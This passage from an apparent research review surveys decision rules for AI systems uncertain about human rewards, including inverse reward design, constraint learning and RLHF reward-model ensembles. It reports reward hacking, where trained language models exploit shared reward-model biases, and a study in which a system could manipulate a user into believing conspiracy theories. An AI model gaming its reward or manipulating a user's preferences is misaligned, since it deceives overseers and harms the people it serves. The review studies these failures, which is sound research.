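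Economists often have a common scale already. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) reviews how they use minimax regret to turn studies into advice for governments. Opocher suggests interpreting worst-case regret as the most a policymaker might have to pay to compensate people for wrong decisions, but accepts that this payment may not correspond to any real quantity. To interpret regret this way in the example, we would need to know how much a dollar is worth under each reward.

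### Completing a ranking with maximin

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, show how a cautious person could extend a unanimity rule to a complete ranking of options. Their decision maker knows what each outcome is worth to her but can't settle on one probability distribution over what will happen, so she keeps a set of them. A choice is objectively rational if she can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others can't convince her that it is wrong. Under the unanimity rule, she can convince others that option f is at least as good as option g when f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every distribution in the set. She ranks the remaining pairs by maximin, comparing each option's lowest expected utility.

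The step from one ranking to the other assumes that she is cautious. If she can't show that an uncertain option is at least as good as a sure one, she treats the sure one as at least as good. Each uncertain option is then worth the same to her as the best sure thing it matches or beats under every distribution, so its value is its lowest expected utility. There are other ways to complete a ranking. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2020) compares a cautious person, who values a complicated option by the best simple one that it is sure to match or beat, with a reckless person, who uses an upper bound instead. *From Preferences to Choice* (Girlanda, 2014) extends the theory to people who consider several ways of completing their ranking.

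None of this carries over directly to a set of rewards. In the theory of Gilboa and colleagues, a sure $100 has the same utility whichever distribution is correct, because the distributions differ only in the probabilities they assign to outcomes. Candidate rewards assign different values to the outcomes themselves, so there may be no option with a known, constant value to compare the others with. Plan C scores 0 under both rewards only because of how we chose each reward's zero point. For their worst-frame rule, Naik and Reck similarly had to assume a starting situation in which the person is equally well off in every frame.

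Worst-case rules can also be inconsistent over time. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) describes someone deciding whether to approve a policy that is equally likely to do harm (an effect between −3 and −1) or good (between 1 and 3). She also believes that its expected effect is zero, so approval has an expected loss of zero and ties with rejection. Suppose a study will correctly show whether the policy does harm or good 90% of the time. If she works out the worst case separately for each possible result and then averages, approval has an expected loss of 0.8, so she rejects it. She has assumed large effects if the result is discouraging and small effects if it is encouraging, although no single belief in her set implies both.

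### Planning for the worst reward

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that uncertainty about a reward is harmless for a given task if all the rewards that fit the data give the same answer. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much a learner can lose when those answers differ. The learner picks the output whose largest loss across the rewards that fit the data is smallest. Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for that task.

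In their small experiment, a simulated person called Alice values three kinds of object on a road, and the learner has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true difference in score is 0.39. The learner's evidence is one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of single trips. The rewards that fit all of it put the difference anywhere between −0.62 and 1.02, so the evidence doesn't determine which policy she prefers. The learner reports the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. If it had picked an arbitrary reward from the set, it could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

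Those figures are finite because rewards in the experiment lie between 0 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli return to the problem of bounds in a second paper, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), which is about acting in environments where nobody has watched the demonstrator. They sort existing methods into three groups. Best-case methods take any reward from the set and plan as if it were true. Worst-case methods minimise the largest regret over the set, and average-case methods minimise a weighted average of the regrets.

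Without bounds on the rewards, worst-case planning can fail to distinguish any policy from any other. When the road to work closed, so that setting off led back home, one set of rewards that fitted the woman's earlier behaviour made staying better by 0.5, and another made setting off better by 8.5. Both still fit if we multiply them by any positive number, so whatever the learner does, even if it randomises, its regret under one of them can be as large as we like. Lazzati and Metelli prove this with a similar example.

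Bounding the rewards makes the regrets finite but also affects the decision. If each reward must lie between −1 and 1, the worst-case regret is 2 for staying at home and 1.8 for setting off every morning, and the best mixture is to set off on 53% of mornings. If rewards must instead be nonnegative and sum to 1, as Kim and colleagues require, the two regrets are 1 and 0.47, and the best mixture is to set off on 68% of mornings. The woman's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one bound to the other. Under either bound, the learner keeps sending her down a closed road, because the set includes rewards under which she likes setting off for its own sake.

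Minimising worst-case regret is also hard to compute. A linear program can compare any two policies over the whole set, but regret compares a policy with the best one available, which changes from reward to reward. The learner could run one linear program for every rival policy, but there are usually far too many rivals. Finding a policy's largest regret means maximising a convex function, which can have a separate peak at each corner of the set. Maximin is much easier, because linear-programming duality turns the search for the best policy into a single linear program, but the result depends on where each reward's zero point is set.

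Another weakness, Opocher notes, is that the worst case is often an implausible extreme. He suggests that an analyst could recalculate it from the possibilities that remain after observing the data.

### Planning for the average reward

Minimising average regret is simpler because it is the same as maximising the average score, since the best available score under each reward doesn't depend on what the learner does. A policy's average score over the rewards in the set equals its score under their average, called the centroid. The learner can therefore compute the centroid and plan as if it were the true reward.

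Lazzati and Metelli found a formula for the centroid. If the demonstrator chooses perfectly, the formula gives 1 to each action she takes and 0 to every other action in the situations she visits. Each reward that fits her behaviour combines a freely chosen value V for each situation with a loss of zero or more for each action she doesn't take. Lazzati and Metelli limit V to a range centred on zero, so it averages to zero, and give all the losses the same range, so they all have the same positive average. Her own actions therefore have an average reward of zero, and the others all have the same negative average. Rescaling turns these averages into 1 and 0.

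If a woman makes random mistakes, the centroid depends on how often she takes each action. If she goes to work on 90% of mornings, the centroid under the Boltzmann model is 0 for going and −2.2 for staying.

The learner can estimate the centroid from demonstrations alone, and needs few of them if the demonstrator chooses perfectly and always acts the same way in the same situation. Suppose she visits 100 situations, and each appears in at least 5% of her recorded runs. By their bound, 185 sufficiently long runs are enough to find the centroid exactly with at least 99% probability.

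An average requires weights, which act as a prior over rewards. Lazzati and Metelli show that even giving equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1 favours some policies. In one of their examples, with two situations and two actions in each, one of the four policies is optimal under only a sixth of the rewards as the discount factor approaches 1. Their own limits on V and on the losses give every policy the same weight. They present this as a mathematical device, not as a belief about how people's rewards are distributed. As a belief, it would be strange, since it makes a person who never eats as likely as one who eats every day. It may also fail to treat policies equally once the environment changes.

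When the road closes, the centroid still gives 1 for setting off and 0 for staying, so the learner sends the woman out every morning and she gets nowhere. Lazzati and Metelli saw similar behaviour in grid simulations where each arrow moved the agent in the opposite direction in the new environment. Planning with the centroid largely repeated the demonstrator's actions, although they now led elsewhere. This is sensible if the demonstrator valued the actions themselves rather than where they led.

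### When copying is enough

The learner can copy the demonstrator in the environment where it watched her. By the definition of a suboptimality tolerance, copying her falls short of optimal by at most the declared amount under every feasible reward, including the true one if the tolerance is correct.

Using the set may improve this guarantee only slightly. Suppose the woman goes to work, her tolerance is 0.1, and rewards are nonnegative and sum to 1. Copying her has a worst-case regret of 0.1. The minimax-regret policy is to toss a weighted coin once and keep her at home permanently with a probability of 10%. This lowers the worst-case regret to 0.09, which hardly justifies interfering with her life.

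If the tolerance is zero, no policy beats the person's own under any feasible reward. Bernheim and Rangel's result that nobody can improve on a choice in the welfare-relevant domain has the same structure. In both cases the analyst builds deference to the person into the method, so neither result shows that she chooses well.

The noisy models are an exception. A learner that copies a woman who goes to work on 90% of mornings also copies her mistakes. Lazzati and Metelli prove that planning with the centroid in the original environment gives an optimal policy under her true reward, provided the model of her mistakes is right. In the office example, this policy would send her to work every morning.

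Otherwise, the set is useful mainly where the learner can't copy her or would gain nothing by doing so. The actions may lead somewhere new, or a new constraint, such as a spending limit, may rule out what she used to do. In these cases, however, the rewards in the set also tend to imply different best actions, as they did when the road closed. The analyst can reduce these differences by assuming more about the form of the reward. In the example of the apple and the pear, the reward depended only on the fruit, and with a discount factor of 0.9 every reward that fitted implied the same option in a choice she had never faced.

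### Asking the person

If the rewards favor different plans, the learner can also ask the person. In the example with three plans, one reliable answer to "A or B?" would eliminate one of the two rewards and reduce the largest regret from 4 to 0. But the learner needs to know the scale of the rewards to decide whether to ask. If the burden of answering is 1 unit, the question is worthwhile. If we divide both rewards by ten and leave that burden unchanged, the question is no longer worthwhile, because it reduces the largest regret by only 0.4.

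Benavoli and colleagues study an assistant that can act, do nothing, or leave the decision to a person, who can then switch it off. They prove that the assistant will always remain under her supervision if she is fully rational. If her rationality is limited, it will stay under it only if it represents its own uncertainty about what she wants. It can do this by keeping a set of possible rewards instead of only its best guess.

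However, her answer is one more choice, and if she gets it wrong, the learner may eliminate the true reward. Leaving the decision to her avoids this problem, but then the learner adds nothing to her own judgment.

### Baselines and inertia

The economist Truman Bewley proposed that people who can't rank two options keep what they already have, which he called inertia. A learner that leaves its baseline only for a unanimous improvement follows the same rule. It needs no common scale or zero, and it can't cycle, because the unanimity ranking is transitive. But its final choice can depend on the order in which options appear. For example, a learner that starts at C moves to A and later turns down B if A becomes available first, but moves to B and stays there if B does.

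Inertia differs from doing nothing whenever the best plan depends on the reward. A learner that did nothing in that case would leave the person with C, although A and B are both better for her under either reward.

The learner can also combine a baseline with maximin by scoring each plan as a gain over the baseline and choosing the plan whose smallest gain is largest. The baseline has a gain of zero, so the chosen plan never scores below it under any reward in the set. Subtracting 10 from reward 1 no longer changes the choice, because it lowers the baseline's score by the same amount. But the scale of each reward still matters. With C as the baseline, the learner picks B, but it switches to A if we divide reward 1 by ten.

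The baseline matters more when the rewards agree on the ranking of fewer plans. With positive tolerances and no further assumptions, the unanimity ranking over Kim and colleagues' set of rewards is empty, so a learner with inertia would never leave its baseline. As the baseline, the analyst might choose the person's present situation, what she would do without the system, or a copy of her past behaviour. None of these is automatically safe. For example, a car that stops steering when its candidate rewards rank two routes differently may do more harm than one that takes either route.

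### When the person's rewards change

A feasible set usually contains guesses about one fixed reward. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider people whose rewards change, sometimes because of the AI system itself. In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob currently scores each showing at −100, but would score it at 100 if he came to believe the theories. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's scores, each given at the time of the showing, will turn him into a believer if it plans far enough ahead, because the later gains outweigh the initial loss.

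Carroll and colleagues call a policy π unambiguously desirable if it does at least as well as inaction under every reward function θ that the person could come to have:

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ \ge\ EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every } \theta.$$

Here EU is the expected total reward and π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the paper keeps those that can't be improved under one reward function without becoming worse under another. It compares this with seven other objectives, such as maximising the person's initial or final reward, each of which can lead to a policy worse than inaction under at least one of her reward functions.

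The test compares scores only within each reward function, so it needs no common scale. Like P* when each frame has its own utility function, it requires agreement among all the functions, so adding a reward function can never make the test easier to pass. The set includes reward functions that the person would have only if the system manipulated her. The preferences of a version of her that nobody wants to create can therefore rule out a policy that is better for her as she is. In Bob's case only inaction passes, because the present Bob objects to every conspiracy theory he would see. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this may happen in many settings.

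Inaction can also be hard to define. In another of their examples, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later asks it to order fast food. If the assistant does nothing, she gets no fast food, which is what she wanted at first but not what she wants now. Carroll and colleagues argue that a baseline is still useful for analysis, and that developers should be especially careful where they can't define one. If no policy except inaction passes the test, they suggest reconsidering whether to build the system.

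## Tests of agents that plan cautiously over several rewards

Researchers have tested cautious planning on simulated robots, simulated drivers and language models. In some tests the agent allowed for every possibility that fitted a few stated constraints, so its guarantee held as long as the constraints were true. In others it used only a sample, such as 2,000 rewards drawn from a probability distribution or five trained models. A sample gives no such guarantee, because the chosen plan may score lower under the true reward than under anything in the sample.

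### Staying within what safe drivers do

Drivers want to go to different places but share the same rules. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, describe an agent that keeps to the rules without knowing either the rules or where anyone wants to go. The analyst lists features of driving, such as speeding and following too closely, and measures how often each demonstrator does each one. Write f(π) for these frequencies under policy π. The agent may pursue any goal as long as its own frequencies are a weighted average of the demonstrators':

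$$f(\pi)=\sum_i \lambda_i f(\pi_i),\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\lambda_i=1.$$

Each rule puts a limit on a weighted sum of the features. If every demonstrator keeps within the limit, so does any average of them. The agent is therefore safe if all the demonstrators were, even if they chose their routes badly. Lindner and colleagues also prove that no set of policies larger than these averages is certain to be safe, because any other policy would break some possible rule that allows everything the demonstrators did. The agent does only what every rule that fits the demonstrations would allow, so it applies unanimity to rules instead of rewards.

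The agent is very cautious. Suppose one driver speeds 20% of the time and never follows too closely, while another follows too closely 10% of the time and never speeds. The agent is allowed to speed 10% of the time and follow too closely 5% of the time, but not to avoid both, because neither driver avoided both and the agent doesn't know that these are faults.

The first test used grids of 100 squares with 20 goals and limits on how often the agent could enter 10 of the squares. Over 100 random repetitions, the agent always kept within the limits, and with more demonstrations it approached the best safe policy. Lindner and colleagues compared it with three versions of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. None learned safe policies, even though one was given the demonstrators' rewards. The researchers also tested an idealised imitator that reused whichever demonstrator's policy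 best suited the new goal. It did as well as the agent until the researchers changed how moves worked, and then it broke the limits.

In the second test, a simulated car had to cross a junction among other traffic. The agent needed about 200 demonstrations to drive well. With fewer, the search often found no policy in the safe set, so the car stood still before the junction by default. With enough demonstrations of only left and right turns, it could also drive straight on safely. The cars that used inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances.

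The guarantee depends on the demonstrators and the list of features. If one demonstrator breaks a rule, the agent may break it just as often. If the list leaves out pedestrians, the method does not protect them. In the driving test, the researchers wrote the rules and gave the agent exactly the four features that the rules concerned, so the true rules were sure to be among the candidates. The rules were also loose, since a "safe" car could be in a collision in up to 5% of time steps.

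### Asking before changing anything

A robot can also treat everything nobody has mentioned as off limits. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, consider a robot that knows its task, such as turning off a switch, but not which side effects its user would mind. If it might dirty ten carpets, there are 1,024 possible combinations of carpets the user cares about. The robot takes only routes acceptable under all of them. This is safe if what she has told the robot is correct, and it requires no model of how she makes choices.

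The robot may then ask her about a few carpets to find a faster route. Suppose it has three shortcuts and a slow route that avoids every carpet. Crossing carpets A and B saves 10 minutes, crossing C alone saves 9, and crossing A alone saves 8. The robot can ask about only two carpets. If it asks about A and B, the carpets on the fastest shortcut, and she minds both but not C, it misses a saving of 9 minutes. If it asks about A and C instead, the most it can lose compared with a better question is 2 minutes, when she minds only C. Under minimax regret, the robot therefore asks about A and C.

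Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 1,500 random layouts of a 6-by-6 grid with ten carpets. Their algorithm chose questions as good as those found by exhaustive search. A simpler heuristic that starts from the fastest route did nearly as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets, but fell behind as that number grew. The gap was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten mattered.

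The researchers scored questions on a scale where 0 was the best question and 1 a useless one, so the results don't show how much time the robot lost by being cautious. They also made sure that every layout had a route without carpets. Their follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, deals with robots that have no known safe plan. Such a robot asks as few questions as possible to find a safe plan or prove that none exists. In both cases, a wrong answer from the user can make the robot do something she would object to.

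Questions also help when the agent is uncertain about the reward for the task itself. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) compared two rules for choosing a policy between questions, minimax regret and maximin. Minimax regret produced policies with much lower regret under the true reward.

### Doubting the designer's reward

A reward that a designer writes down may contain mistakes. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the written reward as evidence about the true one. In their example, a designer named Alice wants her robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She has only dirt paths and grass in mind, so she forgets to penalise lava.

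They assume that Alice is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the environment she has in mind. If w is the true set of weights on the terrain types and w̃ is the set she writes down, then

$$P(\tilde w\mid w)\ \propto\ \exp\big(\beta\, w\cdot\phi(\tilde w)\big),$$

where φ(w̃) measures how much of each terrain the robot would cover in that environment if it followed her reward. This is the Boltzmann model applied to writing a reward. There is no lava in the environment she has in mind, so the weight on lava drops out of the formula. The robot learns nothing about lava from her reward, even if she happened to give it a number.

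The robot draws a sample of rewards that are plausible given the reward Alice wrote and plans for the worst of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested it on maps where 5% of the squares were lava and counted how often it entered one. A robot that followed the written reward literally often drove through lava on its way to the target, while the cautious robot mostly went around. The cautious robot also did better than the literal one when it had no lava detector, only 50 measurements of each square. But both robots did worse when Alice first trained a classifier to label each square as grass, dirt or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. The cautious robot did worse because it had to infer weights on the raw measurements from behaviour planned with the classifier's labels, and those labels were not a weighted sum of the measurements.

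The success depended partly on how the researchers defined the worst case, which required a common zero point for the rewards. If every reward gives the robot's starting position the same value, the robot tends to stay there when the rewards disagree. The researchers got better results by setting the value of average behaviour in Alice's original environment to zero. They also let the worst reward change at every step of a route. This is more pessimistic than using any single reward for the whole route, but it works better with a small sample, which may not contain one reward that is bad for every dangerous terrain. They chose these settings after preliminary tests in similar environments.

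The robot also avoids good surprises, so it would go around an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it goes around lava. None of the test maps contained a welcome surprise, so counting lava squares doesn't measure this drawback. No human designer took part in the tests. The researchers picked the written reward at random in the simpler tests and fixed it themselves in the harder ones. They warn that the method can't be expected to work unless the robot's initial range of rewards includes something close to the true one. If the robot described terrain only by its colour, for example, that range might not include a reward that penalised lava correctly.

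### Planning for the worst few percent

Planning for the single worst reward can make an agent too cautious to be useful. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, instead use the average score over the worst few percent of sampled rewards, which financial analysts call conditional value at risk. With 2,000 sampled rewards and a threshold of 5%, this is the average over the 100 rewards under which the agent's plan scores lowest. The user can also choose how much weight to give this average and how much to give the average over all 2,000.

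In the first test, an agent decided when to replace the parts of an ageing machine. Leaving old parts in place cost little on average but occasionally cost a great deal. An agent that planned for the average outcome never replaced anything, while one that planned for the worst 1% of outcomes always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Brown and colleagues found that the agent could greatly improve its worst outcomes by giving up a little of its average return.

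The second test gave the agent one demonstration, in which someone walked over white squares and avoided red ones. From some other squares, the shortest way out led over red, and the demonstration didn't show how bad red was. A simplified version has two possible rewards:

| Route | White costs 1, red costs 5 | White costs 3, red costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Four white squares | −4 | −12 |
| One white square and one red | −6 | −7 |

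An agent that maximises its lowest total score takes the shortcut over red, because the shortcut's lowest score is −7 and the white route's is −12. Now suppose the agent measures its scores relative to those of a demonstrator who crossed four white squares. The white route then scores 0 under both rewards, while the shortcut scores −2 under one and 5 under the other, so the agent stays on white. In Brown and colleagues' simulation, the agent that used total scores also took the shortcut, and the one that compared itself with the demonstrator avoided red when it gave full weight to the worst cases.

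Both agents scored better than maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and an older method that plans for the worst possible reward. But the researchers scored every method on the same 2,000 rewards that their own agents had used for planning. They did this to avoid picking one reward as the true one. The result shows that their agents were good at handling the uncertainty they were given, but not that they would have served the demonstrator better than the other methods.

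The sampled rewards came from the Boltzmann model, so if the person being modeled made systematic mistakes, the whole sample could be wrong in the same direction. Brown and colleagues say that their method doesn't guarantee safety.

### Several reward models for one language model

Developers often use human comparisons of answers to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a new answer. They then train a language model to produce answers that score highly, or have it write many answers and keep the best-scoring one. Either way, the resulting answers may exploit the reward model's mistakes, a problem called reward hacking. A common defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Most reward models assume that people choose between two answers according to the Boltzmann model, and none is guaranteed to match the true reward.

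In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested groups of five reward models. They gave the models a common zero point by training each one to keep the average score of each pair of answers close to zero.

On a summarising task, researchers used reward models to select the best of many summaries, then counted how often it beat one from the original language model. It won 85.3% of the time on average with a single reward model, 87.3% with the average score of five models that differed only in their final training, and 90% with the average score of five that differed from the start of training. Using the lowest of the five scores was generally worse than using the average, although it did slightly better with some smaller models.

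Further training against the ensemble revealed mistakes that all five reward models shared. In one task, lists appeared in about 8% of the answers people had compared, but in about half of the language model's answers after training. In another, summaries doubled in length, although people had only slightly preferred longer ones. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the language model wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. Every reward model gave high scores to these changes, so combining the models didn't help.

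Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give a formula that covers several ways of combining scores:

$$\tilde r=-\tau\,\log\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big].$$

Here r is the score from a randomly chosen reward model. The result approaches the average score as τ grows and the lowest score as τ approaches zero. If the scores follow a bell curve, the result equals the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. Hahami and colleagues suggest setting τ to the weight that training already gives to keeping the language model close to its original version. They say using the lowest score works poorly because it discards the rest of the ensemble's information.

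The formula also shows why no choice of τ corrects a shared mistake. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 2 and the other two score it 0. Now suppose all ten also like its length and add 5 points for it:

| Rule | Without the shared mistake | With the shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| Formula with τ = 1 | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 5 |

Each rule keeps all 5 points. If another answer deserves 4 points and gets 4 from every model, all three rules wrongly prefer the long answer. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result for averaging. As an ensemble grows, the models' independent mistakes cancel, but training converges on the behaviour their shared bias favours.

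*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that a bias shared by all the reward models cannot be detected from their scores alone. If ten models all give an answer 7, it may deserve 7, or it may deserve 2, with all ten overrating it by 5. The scores are identical in both cases. This is a milder form of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because disagreement between reward models reveals some errors but not those they all share.

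In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. At that level of correlation, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to no more than 1.8. The 1.5 estimate may be too low, because the test measured errors against another model's scores, and that model's own mistakes look like errors that all four share.

They also ran a test in which the correct answers were known. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school maths questions, and five reward models helped to choose one:

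| Way of choosing | Correct answers out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| Average of five | 12 |
| Lowest of five | 13 |
| Perfect choice | 44 |

The ensemble of five models did better than its members did on average, but no way of combining their scores was clearly better than a plain average. Pessimism did not measurably help or hurt here. Even the best rule missed 31 questions for which the language model had written a correct answer.

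Other recent proposals subtract a penalty from uncertain scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the penalty when choosing among finished answers, and *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the lowest estimate from an ensemble during training. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) picks the answer with the highest lower confidence bound and proves that, under its assumptions, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves it. Penalizing uncertainty protects against having too little data, but not against a bias toward long answers shared by everyone who compares them.

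Afrin and Shihab offer a guarantee that allows for shared errors, but it needs two outside measures of quality whose mistakes are unrelated. For the maths questions, they used the answer key and a separate model. With 80 pairs of answers, the guaranteed limit on error was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs.

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so Afrin and Shihab tried two models from different families as judges instead. The correlation between the two models' rankings was 0.42 on the maths questions and −0.21 on the open-ended ones, so whether an ensemble seemed to choose well depended on which model judged it.
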